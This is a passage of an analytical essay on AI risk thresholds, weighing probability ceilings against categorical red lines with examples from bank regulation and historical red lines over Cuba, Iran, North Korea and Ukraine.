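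The argument from timing is stronger. Evidence that someone has broken a categorical limit often arrives late, but developers can estimate a system's risk before they build it. Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify that risk repeatedly, starting before training, when they can only forecast the system's abilities, and continuing after release. Governments could then act while the system was still a plan and easy to stop.

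The response can also grow with the amount by which an estimate exceeds the ceiling. Caputo and colleagues propose tiers of risk, each with its responses fixed in advance, which could range from filters on a model's output to a halt in development. In an international agreement, an estimate of twice the ceiling might trigger a compulsory outside audit, ten times the ceiling a suspension of training, and a hundred times the ceiling a cut-off of advanced chips. With such a schedule, governments would not have to search for a middling response, as the Pentagon struggled to do in 2013. They would also be more likely to respond to a small breach if the agreed response were modest, and the group would build a record of responding before a large breach occurred.

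The stakes could also make a response to a breached probability ceiling more credible. If an estimate puts the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 100 a year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, and some of the dead could be citizens of the countries that have to respond. By contrast, a country can break a rule about launch procedures or self-replication without endangering anyone, and its rivals may decide that the matter isn't worth a quarrel. If Press is right that leaders believe threats from opponents with enough at stake, a response should become more credible as the estimate rises, provided that the responding governments believe the estimate and the target knows that they do.

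A probability ceiling set in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. They concede that a company that can't argue about the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate in the first place.

### What governments and companies have adopted

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments agreed for the first time at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Sixteen companies also committed to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. But their commitment let them define these thresholds by what a model can do instead of by the estimated chance of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues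 found that frontier developers most often choose capabilities.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no framework that expressed the tolerated risk as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or badly injured people in the thousands, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

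Legislators have taken a similar approach. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate and model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. These rules define a catastrophe and call for developers to assess its risk, but they set no maximum probability above which the assessment would trigger a response.

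*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as one option, that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a preset limit before certifying a system for use. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends modelling the risk with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of causes in which new evidence about one factor, such as an AI system's skill at finding software flaws, changes the calculated probability of the others. Jackson and colleagues explain that crossing such a threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

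Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control over a superintelligent system. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he thinks that if several companies used the same agreed method, they could create the political pressure for safety measures. He puts the danger from such a system at 90 percent.

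Treaty proposals mostly avoid estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that they identify high-risk systems by the computing power used to train them. Officials can measure computing power fairly easily, though Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk.

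Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but as a condition for relaxing a limit. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, and a council of experts might estimate the chance of, say, human extinction over the next 25 years to help decide when to raise the cap. He expects disagreement, because a signatory could assess the dangers differently from the council or be more or less cautious, and would see a binding estimate as a loss of sovereignty. He recommends that a new organisation propose conditions within five years, which the signatories would then need to agree to.

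Finke's use of an estimate has an advantage over using one to trigger punishment. If the parties can't agree whether the danger has fallen, the cap stays where it is for the time being, whereas a developer carries on if they can't agree whether it has exceeded a ceiling.

### Three assessors and one ceiling

Equally qualified assessors can easily disagree about a system's risk. Suppose the treaty sets the ceiling at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and three such assessors estimate a system's annual chance at 1 in a million, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100. Whether the system has crossed the line depends on how the treaty combines their estimates.

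| Method | Combined estimate | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) | About 1 in 12,600 | About four-fifths |
| Arithmetic mean (the sum divided by three) | About 1 in 300 | More than 33 times |

All three methods are defensible. The median prevents one extreme estimate from determining the result. The geometric mean suits estimates spread over several powers of ten, where people tend to be wrong by some factor rather than by a fixed amount. The arithmetic mean is correct if each assessor is equally likely to be right, since a one-in-three chance that the true probability is 1 in 100 already implies an overall probability of at least 1 in 300.

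The arithmetic mean can also stay above the ceiling when the pessimist is given much less weight. If the other two assessors share the remaining weight equally, anyone who thinks the pessimist has more than about a 0.75 percent chance of being right should conclude that the risk is over the ceiling. Without lying, a cautious government can therefore treat serious disagreement among experts as a breach in itself, and a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can cite the median.

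Each method can also be manipulated in a different way. An assessor friendly to the developer who changed 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would cut the geometric mean to a tenth and hardly move the arithmetic mean. If any one of the three doubled their estimate, the geometric mean would equal the ceiling. Under the arithmetic mean, the pessimist practically decides alone, and would have to lower their estimate to about 1 in 4,000 before the group's figure met the ceiling. The median is harder to manipulate, but whoever holds the middle view decides the result, so governments would fight over appointments.

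Weather forecasters also combine rival models. Jackson and colleagues describe how forecasters can weight each model by its past accuracy and take a weighted arithmetic mean. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so there is nothing to base the weights on.

The individual estimates are also open to bias. To make it harder for a company to steer the result, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a danger into steps and giving each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, five assessors might separately estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea and with acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent. But these estimates are then multiplied together, so if every assessor shaded their figure down by half, the product would fall 32-fold, almost enough to bring a probability of 1 in 300 under the ceiling.

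Most current models also treat such steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified because a system that is good at one tends to be good at others. If two steps each have a 10 percent chance of success, treating them as independent gives a 1 percent chance that both succeed. If the same skill decides both, the true chance could be close to 10 percent.

### Why waiting does not settle the argument

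If the chance of a catastrophe in any year is p, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95 percent confidence, one needs a run of quiet years so long that it would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening if p were the true annual chance. The required number of years is about 3 divided by p, which statisticians call the rule of three. That is about 30,000 independent years without a catastrophe for p = 1 in 10,000, and about 300 million for Russell's 1 in 100 million.

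Ten quiet years would rule out only annual rates above about 26 percent. They would hardly affect the dispute among the three assessors, because ten quiet years would be 90 percent likely even if the pessimist were right. The pessimist could reasonably give the same estimate afterward.

Running many systems at once doesn't make up for the missing years. A thousand copies of a model would accumulate 30,000 system-years in three decades, but copies share the same flaws, so their years aren't independent. Systems in the third decade would also differ from those in the first. A catastrophe would be strong evidence that a low estimate had been wrong, but the trigger was meant to prompt a response before one happened.

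Smaller events can help a little in checking risk estimates. Caputo and colleagues expect minor AI-assisted cyberattacks to come before major ones, and existing reporting systems will record many of them. Researchers can also measure how much a model helps novice hackers with a task and compare the result with the figure assumed in a risk model. Such evidence tests only individual steps in the risk model, and it is most plentiful for cybersecurity. For loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals that its designers and users don't share, Caputo and colleagues think even the severity is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

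### How bank regulators punish a bad estimate

In banking, a probabilistic limit triggers penalties. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, sets out the rule in a version that took effect in January 2023. It applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each day, the bank's model must produce a loss figure that the actual loss should exceed on only 1 percent of days, or about 2.5 days out of 250 trading days. Supervisors count the days when the loss exceeds the figure, called exceptions, and use the count to place the bank in a zone. The zone determines a multiplier used to calculate the bank's capital requirement.

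| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model lands there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89 percent |
| Amber (yellow in older accounts) | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11 percent |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | About 1 in 4,000 |

In the red zone, the supervisor must raise the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use its model. Defenders of an AI ceiling want something very close to this: a number agreed in advance, a graded response, and little room to argue about whether a threshold has been crossed.

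The system works even though the test is rather crude. The Basel Committee calculated that an accurate model will produce exactly five exceptions in 6.7 percent of such periods, and the bank will then be penalized for bad luck. A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should would still have about a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone. Regulators can tolerate both errors because the usual penalty is only a higher capital requirement and they get new evidence every trading day.

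A supervisor could not use such a count for AI catastrophes because they would be too rare. If the chance of one were exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, it would take 25,000 years to expect 2.5 exceptions, and any government would act before the second. Even in banking, the count tests the forecast of ordinary bad days, which happen every few months. It provides very little evidence about whether the bank has correctly judged the chance of a crash that would ruin it, which is the closer parallel to the risk that an AI ceiling is supposed to limit.

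### Naming the assessor, or changing the trigger

Defenders of a ceiling can answer many of these objections by having a treaty settle the disputes in advance. The treaty could name one assessing body, one method and one way of combining estimates, and put a developer in breach when that body publishes a figure above 1 in 10,000. Even if the figure were wrong, it would determine what happens next, as a mistaken court verdict does. Supporters of categorical limits do much the same when they write a specified test into a ban.

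The named body would need strong protection from conflicts of interest and political pressure. Jackson and colleagues report a view that no organisation should help a developer and later audit it. The workshop also discussed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. But participants noted that the climate panel's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred cautious statements of the risk. A panel would face far more pressure if a country could lose access to advanced chips because of its probability estimate than if it only wrote reports.

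A fixed method also becomes outdated. Workshop participants generally wanted new estimates whenever the evidence changed substantially, such as when a much more capable model appeared or someone documented a new kind of attack. If the method no longer suited the new systems, the parties would have to revise it, and by then they would know which countries stood to lose.

The other option is to tie the response to duties that outsiders can observe. A treaty could require a developer to file a risk assessment before training a system above a certain size, let independent auditors examine it, and repeat it after specified events. The response would follow if the assessment was missing, if it failed the audit, or if the developer went ahead regardless. Governments can see that an assessment is missing without agreeing on a probability. The Basel standard already contains a small rule of this sort.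 If a bank can't produce its loss figure for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by failing to calculate it.

A failed assessment is less clear-cut than a missing one. Auditors might reject a report because it left out a required scenario or because the developer had used no outside assessors, and other experts could confirm either fault by reading the report. But if the auditors rejected it because they thought the estimate was too low, the three assessors' disagreement would recur as a dispute over whether the report should pass.

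The drawback of this approach is that the risk itself no longer triggers the response. A developer with complete paperwork would be in compliance even if its system were very dangerous, and a late report would be a breach even if the system were harmless. States could still act early, since the reports would be due before training. But the rule would cover unlisted dangers only as far as the method made assessors look for them, and states could no longer scale the response to the danger, because a missing report does not show how large the danger is. They could instead increase the penalty with each month of delay, with some justification, since a leading developer that persistently refuses to publish an assessment may well have something to hide.

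The penalties would probably have to be mild at first. Other governments might suspend chip supplies over a missing report, but few would risk a serious confrontation over one. That makes the threat believable but weak, and a developer that expected its system to be worth more than the chips might accept the penalty and carry on.

Koessler and colleagues want regulators and companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and, for now, rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis of a strict rule, but could be given more weight if they improve. Touzet and colleagues similarly found that all five industries they studied, from nuclear power to finance, combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks.

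In an international agreement of this kind, negotiators would use the probability to choose the tests and duties, and a test result or a missing report would trigger the response. A government asked to give up trade or risk a quarrel over a missing report would still want to know how dangerous the system was, and the assessors could give it only their estimates.

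## Are precise lines enforced more often? Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine

Supporters of bans on named acts and supporters of reporting requirements both assume that governments act more readily on a clear breach than on a doubtful one. Past red lines allow a rough test of this assumption because some were precise and others were vague, and occasionally the same leader drew one of each on the same day.

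### Gaps that a target can use

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) examines how a target gets what it wants without crossing a red line, whereas most research on threats is about whether the target believes them. The target often uses a *fait accompli*, taking something and leaving the other side to accept the loss or start a fight. Altman thinks four weaknesses in a line make this more likely. The line may be imprecise, so that nobody is sure what it forbids; arbitrary, so that nothing distinguishes it from a line drawn slightly further on; incomplete, so that another route to the same end remains open; or unverifiable.

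Limits on nuclear weapons can be vague, arbitrary, incomplete or hard to verify. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 American officials asked what that meant. They thought having a weapon counted as introducing it, but Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, thought a weapon that nobody had tested or announced did not count. A limit of 20 percent on uranium enrichment is precise but arbitrary, since 21 percent is hardly more dangerous. A ban on enrichment is incomplete because bombs can also be made from plutonium, and a ban on warhead design is nearly impossible to verify because the work can be done in any office. Even with the archives open, historians struggle to establish which states pursued nuclear weapons, and two standard lists differ on Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia.

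Altman tested the idea on every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds of them targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. He also finds that seizures of grey areas were less likely to provoke a war, and this is the finding that bears on enforcement. The significance of the two-thirds figure depends on how common grey areas are. A grey area was eight times as likely to be taken as a clear one if grey areas made up a fifth of the territory that states might have seized, but only equally likely if they made up two-thirds of it.

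Governments tend to be clearer about what they demand than about how they will punish defiance. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev catalogued threats of economic sanctions made between 1971 and 2000. The side making the threat was specific about its demand in 74 percent of cases and about the consequences in only 47 percent. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, advises only against being vague about both the demand and the consequences.

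### Reasons to stay vague

Lebovic (2016), writing about Iran's nuclear programme, thinks governments often have good reasons to leave even the demand unclear. If a government declares a line, the target learns how far it can safely go and can "snuggle up to the line". When challenged, the government may also have to act on a matter it would otherwise have let pass, mainly to protect its credibility.

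A vague red line can restrain a state more than a precise one, but only if the state expects a large enough loss from the response. Suppose a state wants 100 kilograms of a material and values each kilogram equally. If an opponent declares a line at 80, the state will stop just short of it unless the expected loss from the response is worth less than 20 kilograms. Now suppose the opponent hides the line, and the state thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100. Each kilogram above 60 then adds a fortieth to the chance of crossing it. If the expected loss is worth more than 40 kilograms, the state stops at 60. If it is worth less than 40, the state goes all the way to 100. The hidden line therefore fails to restrain the state when the loss is worth between 20 and 40 kilograms, although a declared line would have worked.

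In May 2017, French president Emmanuel Macron set two red lines in Syria, one precise and one vague. He said France would respond to any use of chemical weapons, and he also made humanitarian access a red line. The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, recounts that by March 2018 a French expert had called the chemical line "invisible" and aid was still not getting into Ghouta. A month later, France joined the strikes that followed the Douma chemical attack. No country launched strikes over humanitarian access. The comparison supports the idea that precise lines are enforced more often, but governments had also treated poison gas as especially abhorrent for a century, while blocked aid had no such history.

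### Cuba, 1962

Fidel Castro's communist government in Cuba turned to the Soviet Union for arms after the American-backed invasion of 1961. President Kennedy's *Statement on Cuba* (1962), issued that September, reported that the Soviets had supplied antiaircraft missiles, torpedo boats and about 3,500 technicians. Kennedy said he had no evidence of an organised combat force from the Soviet bloc, bases provided to Russia, a breach of the treaty on the American base at Guantánamo, "offensive ground-to-ground missiles", or any "other significant offensive capability". If any of these were present, he wrote, "the gravest issues would arise". He repeated the warning nine days later.

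Kennedy's demand was specific, but his threat could have meant anything from a protest note to a war. The warning also came too late, since Khrushchev had decided by June to send the missiles and the ships had been sailing since July. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow of a meeting Kennedy secretly recorded, National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy says the Soviets had probably decided before the warnings. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon replies that they hadn't changed their minds afterwards. Kennedy's line failed to reverse a decision, which is harder than preventing one, and nobody knows whether drawing it in April would have prevented the deployment.

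A precise line also did not guarantee that anyone would notice a violation. According to George's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, officials decided on 10 September to avoid flights over western Cuba, and a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October only after they set that decision aside. By then the first missiles had been on the island for about a month.

The recording is unusually good evidence of why Kennedy acted, because he was speaking in private to people he had no need to impress. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the meeting that the missiles did not change the strategic balance, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him they changed it substantially. Kennedy leaned towards McNamara's view, since the Soviets could already blow up the United States. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he said. But he had said he wouldn't allow the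 missiles, and he thought the risks would increase if he now did nothing, so his own declaration had given him a reason to respond.

Kennedy had other reasons to act besides the red line. He worried that Khrushchev would build up the base and then pressure him over Berlin, and others at the meeting feared the effect on Latin America. Congressional elections were three weeks away. The tape establishes that the line had some influence, and that at least one participant thought the missiles themselves mattered very little.

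The precise wording also affected the choice of response. Bundy liked a small strike on the missile sites because the United States would be doing only what it had publicly warned of. The Joint Chiefs preferred doing nothing to hitting the missiles alone, which would leave the aircraft free to retaliate. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Kennedy (1962), his 22 October speech announcing it, cited his two September warnings among the commitments the Soviets had defied. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

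Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how historians came to see the crisis as a dangerous draw that owed much to luck, rather than as an American victory. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, blames both leaders for drawing lines in the month before the crisis that later limited their options. If McNamara was right about the military balance, Hellman's criticism is serious, because the line helped turn a tolerable deployment into a nuclear crisis.

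Kennedy's list of five tests precision better than most comparisons between crises do, because the speaker, the target and the stakes were largely the same for every item. Khrushchev gave up the ground-to-ground missiles twelve days after Kennedy learned of them. "Other significant offensive capability" was vaguer. Washington said it covered the Soviet Il-28 bombers, Khrushchev objected that the aircraft were obsolete, and he took more than three further weeks to agree to remove them. The item on an organised combat force was worded quite clearly, and about 41,000 Soviet troops had arrived in Cuba, far more than the Americans realised. Most eventually left, but Washington never forced a withdrawal, and in 1979 American politicians were startled to learn that a Soviet brigade was still there.

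The vague item took longer to enforce than the precise one, as supporters of precision would expect. But the item on troops, which was about as clear as the one on missiles, went largely unenforced because outsiders couldn't count the troops and cared less about them.

### Iran stays under one line and outgrows it

In September 2012, Netanyahu told the United Nations that his red line was Iran accumulating enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so he wanted to stop Iran before the short last stage. Analysts put the quantity at about 240 kilograms of uranium gas. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the gas by weight, and a fifth of that would be uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which comes to some 32 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors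 civilian nuclear programmes, assumes that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms, and a little would be lost in further enrichment.

Iran never crossed the line while it stood in that form. It turned part of its 20 percent enriched uranium gas into powder for reactor fuel, which kept the remaining gas below the limit. Lebovic notes that Iran stayed below a threshold even before the interim nuclear deal of late 2013 imposed new limits. Netanyahu may have deterred it, but Iran may also have needed the fuel or wanted relief from sanctions.

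Meanwhile, Iran kept installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had almost 20,000 by the time of the deal, up from a couple of hundred a dozen years earlier. Lebovic points out that this was at least as worrying as a larger stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, because the machines could eventually supply a whole arsenal. Netanyahu's line was precise and inspectors could verify it, but it didn't cover centrifuges, so Iran could expand its enrichment capacity without crossing it.

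President Obama drew his line at an Iranian nuclear weapon. Hymans and Gratias trace the difference between his line and Israel's to an Israeli assumption that having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is practically the same as having a bomb. Obama's line gave diplomacy more room, but it left open how close Iran could come to a weapon. In *Defining Our Red Lines*, Singh (2012) wanted Washington to set clearer limits, which he thought would help talks rather than lead to war. He cited an estimate that Iran could have enough uranium for one bomb in as little as two to four months.

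Estimates like this became the usual measure of danger after Trump left the agreement limiting Iran's programme in 2018. In April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, two days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, estimated that Iran's "breakout time", the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, was probably a month. They thought a weapon that fitted on a missile would take another year or two, and that inspectors would have trouble seeing that work. Two governments using the same data could therefore disagree about whether Iran was weeks or years from a bomb.

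By the first half of 2022, Iran had more enriched uranium than Netanyahu's 2012 red line allowed, and no air raid followed. *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran*, published in The American Interest, had complained that the lines kept shifting and that this damaged the credibility of those who set them. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) still urged American policymakers to work out where their line was. It quoted an intelligence report that Iran's activities left it better placed to make a nuclear device "if it chooses to do so".

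### What set off the attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and commanders on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of the sites nine days later. At the time, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran had therefore passed the 2012 limit many times over, but several things could have triggered the attacks.

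On 12 June the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The vote may have given Israel an argument for attacking, but it is unlikely to have prompted the decision, despite the timing. Netanyahu said he had ordered the attack the previous November, and the finding mostly concerned Iran's failure to explain old traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

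Trump had also given Iran sixty days to reach an agreement, and he pointed out that the attack came on day 61. The deadline was very precise, but he presumably did not mean it as a trigger for force, because American aircraft did not take part from the start and American and Iranian negotiators had another meeting arranged for that weekend.

Netanyahu publicly justified starting the war with an estimate that Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year, or perhaps within a few months. He said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. In March, the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that American agencies did not believe Iran was building a weapon. The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said during the fighting that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

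Opportunity mattered too. Lebovic explained years earlier that Israel sets its lines early because it can't destroy deeply buried sites as the United States can, and must act while its bombers can still be effective. By mid-2025 Israel had wrecked much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, which would once have retaliated. The same estimate of Iran's progress might not have led to an attack in 2022, when attacking would have been riskier.

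The strikes on Iran offer some encouragement to supporters of a probability ceiling, because they show that a government will sometimes use force on the basis of an estimate, before the forbidden weapon exists. But Israel thought its survival was in danger and did not need anyone else to agree with its estimate. The United States bombed Iran even though Iran had no nuclear weapon and so had not crossed the line that successive presidents had drawn.

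The next American warning came on 2 January 2026, during large protests in Iran. Trump wrote that if the government violently killed peaceful protesters, the United States would come to their rescue, and that it was "locked and loaded". Within about a week, the security forces had killed protesters on a huge scale. Iran's government later acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and others counted many more. Trump told Iranians that help was on its way, then said he had heard that the killing had stopped, and held back.

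Trump still sent warships to the region, and in February his envoys were negotiating with Iran about its nuclear programme. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. When Trump announced the war, he mentioned the dead protesters but focused on Iran's nuclear programme and missiles. The killing of protesters may have prompted the military build-up, and if so, the threat had consequences. But the war came seven weeks later, was fought largely for other declared reasons, and did not rescue the people Trump had promised to rescue, so it would be generous to call it enforcement of a line about protesters.

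### North Korea tests a bomb

A nuclear test is the clearest red line for a nuclear program. Lebovic sets out the case for using this line, which he associates with the political scientist Jacques Hymans. A test is unmistakable from a distance, and waiting for one avoids punishing countries that hold nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The main objection is that by the time a state tests, it may have hidden enough material and weapons to make an attack pointless or too dangerous. Lebovic calls this the North Korean model.

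President George W. Bush said in 2003 that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, which had just left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea then extracted plutonium from thousands of spent fuel rods. On 3 October 2006 it announced that it would test a bomb. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, replied that North Korea could have a future or these weapons, but not both, and the Security Council warned it not to carry out the test.

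North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Seismometers recorded the test at once and the government announced it, so detection and attribution took hardly any time. Five days later, the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions covering heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. By February 2007 the United States was offering fuel oil in exchange for the closure of North Korea's reactor. North Korea tested another device in 2009.

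The response was quick, and even China and Russia voted for it, but it wasn't the strongest, as it should have been if precision made for strong enforcement. North Korea already had plutonium for several bombs and enough artillery near the border to do terrible damage to Seoul, and China didn't want its neighbour to collapse. Because the line was clear, everyone had the same facts on the same day, but their options were no better.

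Within hours of the test, Bush drew another line, saying that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material. The following spring Israel showed American officials evidence that North Koreans had helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed that September. The United States imposed no particular penalty on North Korea and in 2008 took it off the list of states that sponsor terrorism, because it wanted to keep the disarmament talks alive. Bush had some excuse for not enforcing the line, since the reactor was well under way before he drew it, but he had specified what was forbidden and the culprit was known.

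### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

Ukraine's allies treated Russia's warnings about weapons much as the child in Schelling's example treats being told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, since he is not yet "in" the water. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades a little, until the adult is calling him back from swimming out of sight.

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced in their history. That September, his foreign ministry said more specifically that if the United States sent longer-range missiles, it would cross a red line and become a party to the conflict. The United States had already supplied rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres. Britain sent missiles with a range of over 250 kilometres in May 2023, and the United States later sent missiles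 of a similar class, first a shorter-range version and then a longer-range one. In May 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American weapons at targets just across the Russian border, and the first F-16 fighters arrived that summer.

In September 2024 Putin said that letting Ukraine strike deep into Russia with Western missiles would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia. President Biden permitted such strikes in November. On the day of the first strike, Putin approved a revised doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Two days later Russia fired a new type of intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack any NATO country.

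Small steps can cross a red line without drawing a response because the state that declared the line weighs each step separately. Suppose responding would do Russia 6 units of harm, and the full package of Western weapons would do 10. If all the weapons arrived in one week, responding would be worth it. If they arrived in ten steps that each did 1 unit of harm, no step would justify a response, yet Russia would still suffer all 10. A state can avoid this by committing to respond to the total harm, but then it has to choose a threshold, and its opponent will want to know why the seventh delivery is worse than the sixth.

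In August 2024, after Ukrainian troops had seized land inside Russia, President Volodymyr Zelensky concluded that Russian red lines were an illusion. Critics of Western caution add that the delays led to the loss of Ukrainian lives and territory. The opposite view is that the allies moved in small steps because they took the lines seriously. They waited each time to see what Russia did, and two and a half years passed between the first longer-range rockets and permission to strike deep into Russia. In March 2022 Putin said he would treat any country that imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine as a participant in the war. NATO refused to impose one, and its members sent no armies to fight.

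Sinovets (2023), in *Fifty shades of red*, stresses that Russia's nuclear warnings were ambiguous and caused much fear and speculation. The ambiguity frightened some governments into waiting, and it let Russia overlook each weapons delivery without admitting a retreat. But the threats lost force with repetition, as one weapon after another arrived with little consequence. On the whole, the vagueness seems to have delayed weapons deliveries. Russia's line against a no-fly zone was much more precise, and it held, though NATO governments had strong reasons of their own to avoid shooting down Russian aircraft.

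Russia in turn respected a clear line. Most of the weapons for Ukraine passed through depots in Poland, and Russia did not openly bomb them because NATO had promised to defend its members' territory. When about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland in September 2025, Moscow denied aiming at anything there. Altman would expect this kind of act, since it came close to a clear line and was easy to explain away.

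### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the United States' general line against an Iranian nuclear weapon because Iran was bombed without having crossed it. Delays are counted from the date the crossing became known, unless otherwise noted.

| Line | Precision | How the crossing became known | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba 1962: no offensive ground-to-ground missiles | High for the act, low for the response | Aerial photographs | Blockade, then a bargain that removed the missiles | 8 days from the photographs |
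| Syria 2012: no "whole bunch" of chemical weapons | Low | Videos, samples and intelligence after Ghouta | Threat of strikes, then a disarmament deal | 24 days from the attack to the deal |
| Iran 2012: less than one bomb's worth of medium-enriched uranium | High | Inspectors' measurements in 2022 | Israeli and American bombing, justified by a newer estimate | About 3 years |
| Iran 2026: no killing of peaceful protesters | Medium; no number given | Videos, hospital reports and later official figures | War, mostly for other declared reasons | About 7 weeks from the worst killings |
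| North Korea 2006: no nuclear test | High | Seismometers and an announcement | UN sanctions | 5 days |
| North Korea 2006: no transfer of nuclear material | Fairly high | Israeli intelligence in 2007 | None against North Korea | No response |
| Russia 2022–24: no longer-range Western missiles for Ukraine | Low and shifting | Donors' announcements and use in the field | Mostly further threats; a new missile fired at Ukraine in November 2024 | None for most steps; 2 days for the last |

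The two fastest substantial responses, over Cuba and the North Korean test, both followed precise lines and crossings that were hard to deny. They are the best evidence in these cases that precision helps, and it seems to do so by shortening the argument over whether a line has been crossed. Precision has much less to do with how severe the response is. North Korea crossed the clearest line in the table and lost imports of luxury goods such as cognac. Iran suffered the heaviest attacks when no precise and current line applied to it.

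The severity of the response tracks the danger of responding more closely than it tracks the precision of the line. The United States had overwhelming conventional superiority around Cuba, and Israel and the United States had it over Iran in 2025. Nobody had it over North Korea without risking losses they would not accept, and Russia could not attack NATO's supply lines without risking a war with three nuclear powers. Kim and Martín, in *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, cite recent studies that find nuclear punishment infeasible in most cases, partly because the opponent could still retaliate after being hit. Press's theory, in which opponents weigh power and interests, would also predict most of the last two columns. So would Lebovic, who thinks that technical thresholds distract from policymakers' real disagreement, which is about the other side's intentions. He observes that nobody threatens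 Japan, although it could build a bomb more easily than Iran could.

### Lines that nobody crossed

Seven rows are far too few for statistics. A more serious problem is that the table includes only red lines that were crossed, so it leaves out those that worked. Adding more crossings would not fix this. If precise lines deter more often than vague ones, their main advantage would not appear in a record of crossings.

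It can even reverse the apparent result. Suppose that 200 governments draw precise lines and 200 draw vague ones, and that half of each group are firm and half hollow. Targets rarely cross the firm governments' precise lines, because they know exactly what those lines forbid, but they cross half of the firm governments' vague lines by mistake. They cross half of the hollow governments' lines, whether precise or vague. The invented figures below assume that both firm and hollow governments are more likely to respond when their line was precise.

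| | Precise: crossed | Precise: answered | Vague: crossed | Vague: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 firm governments | 10 | 9 | 50 | 35 |
| 100 hollow governments | 50 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
| All | 60 | 14 | 100 | 37 |

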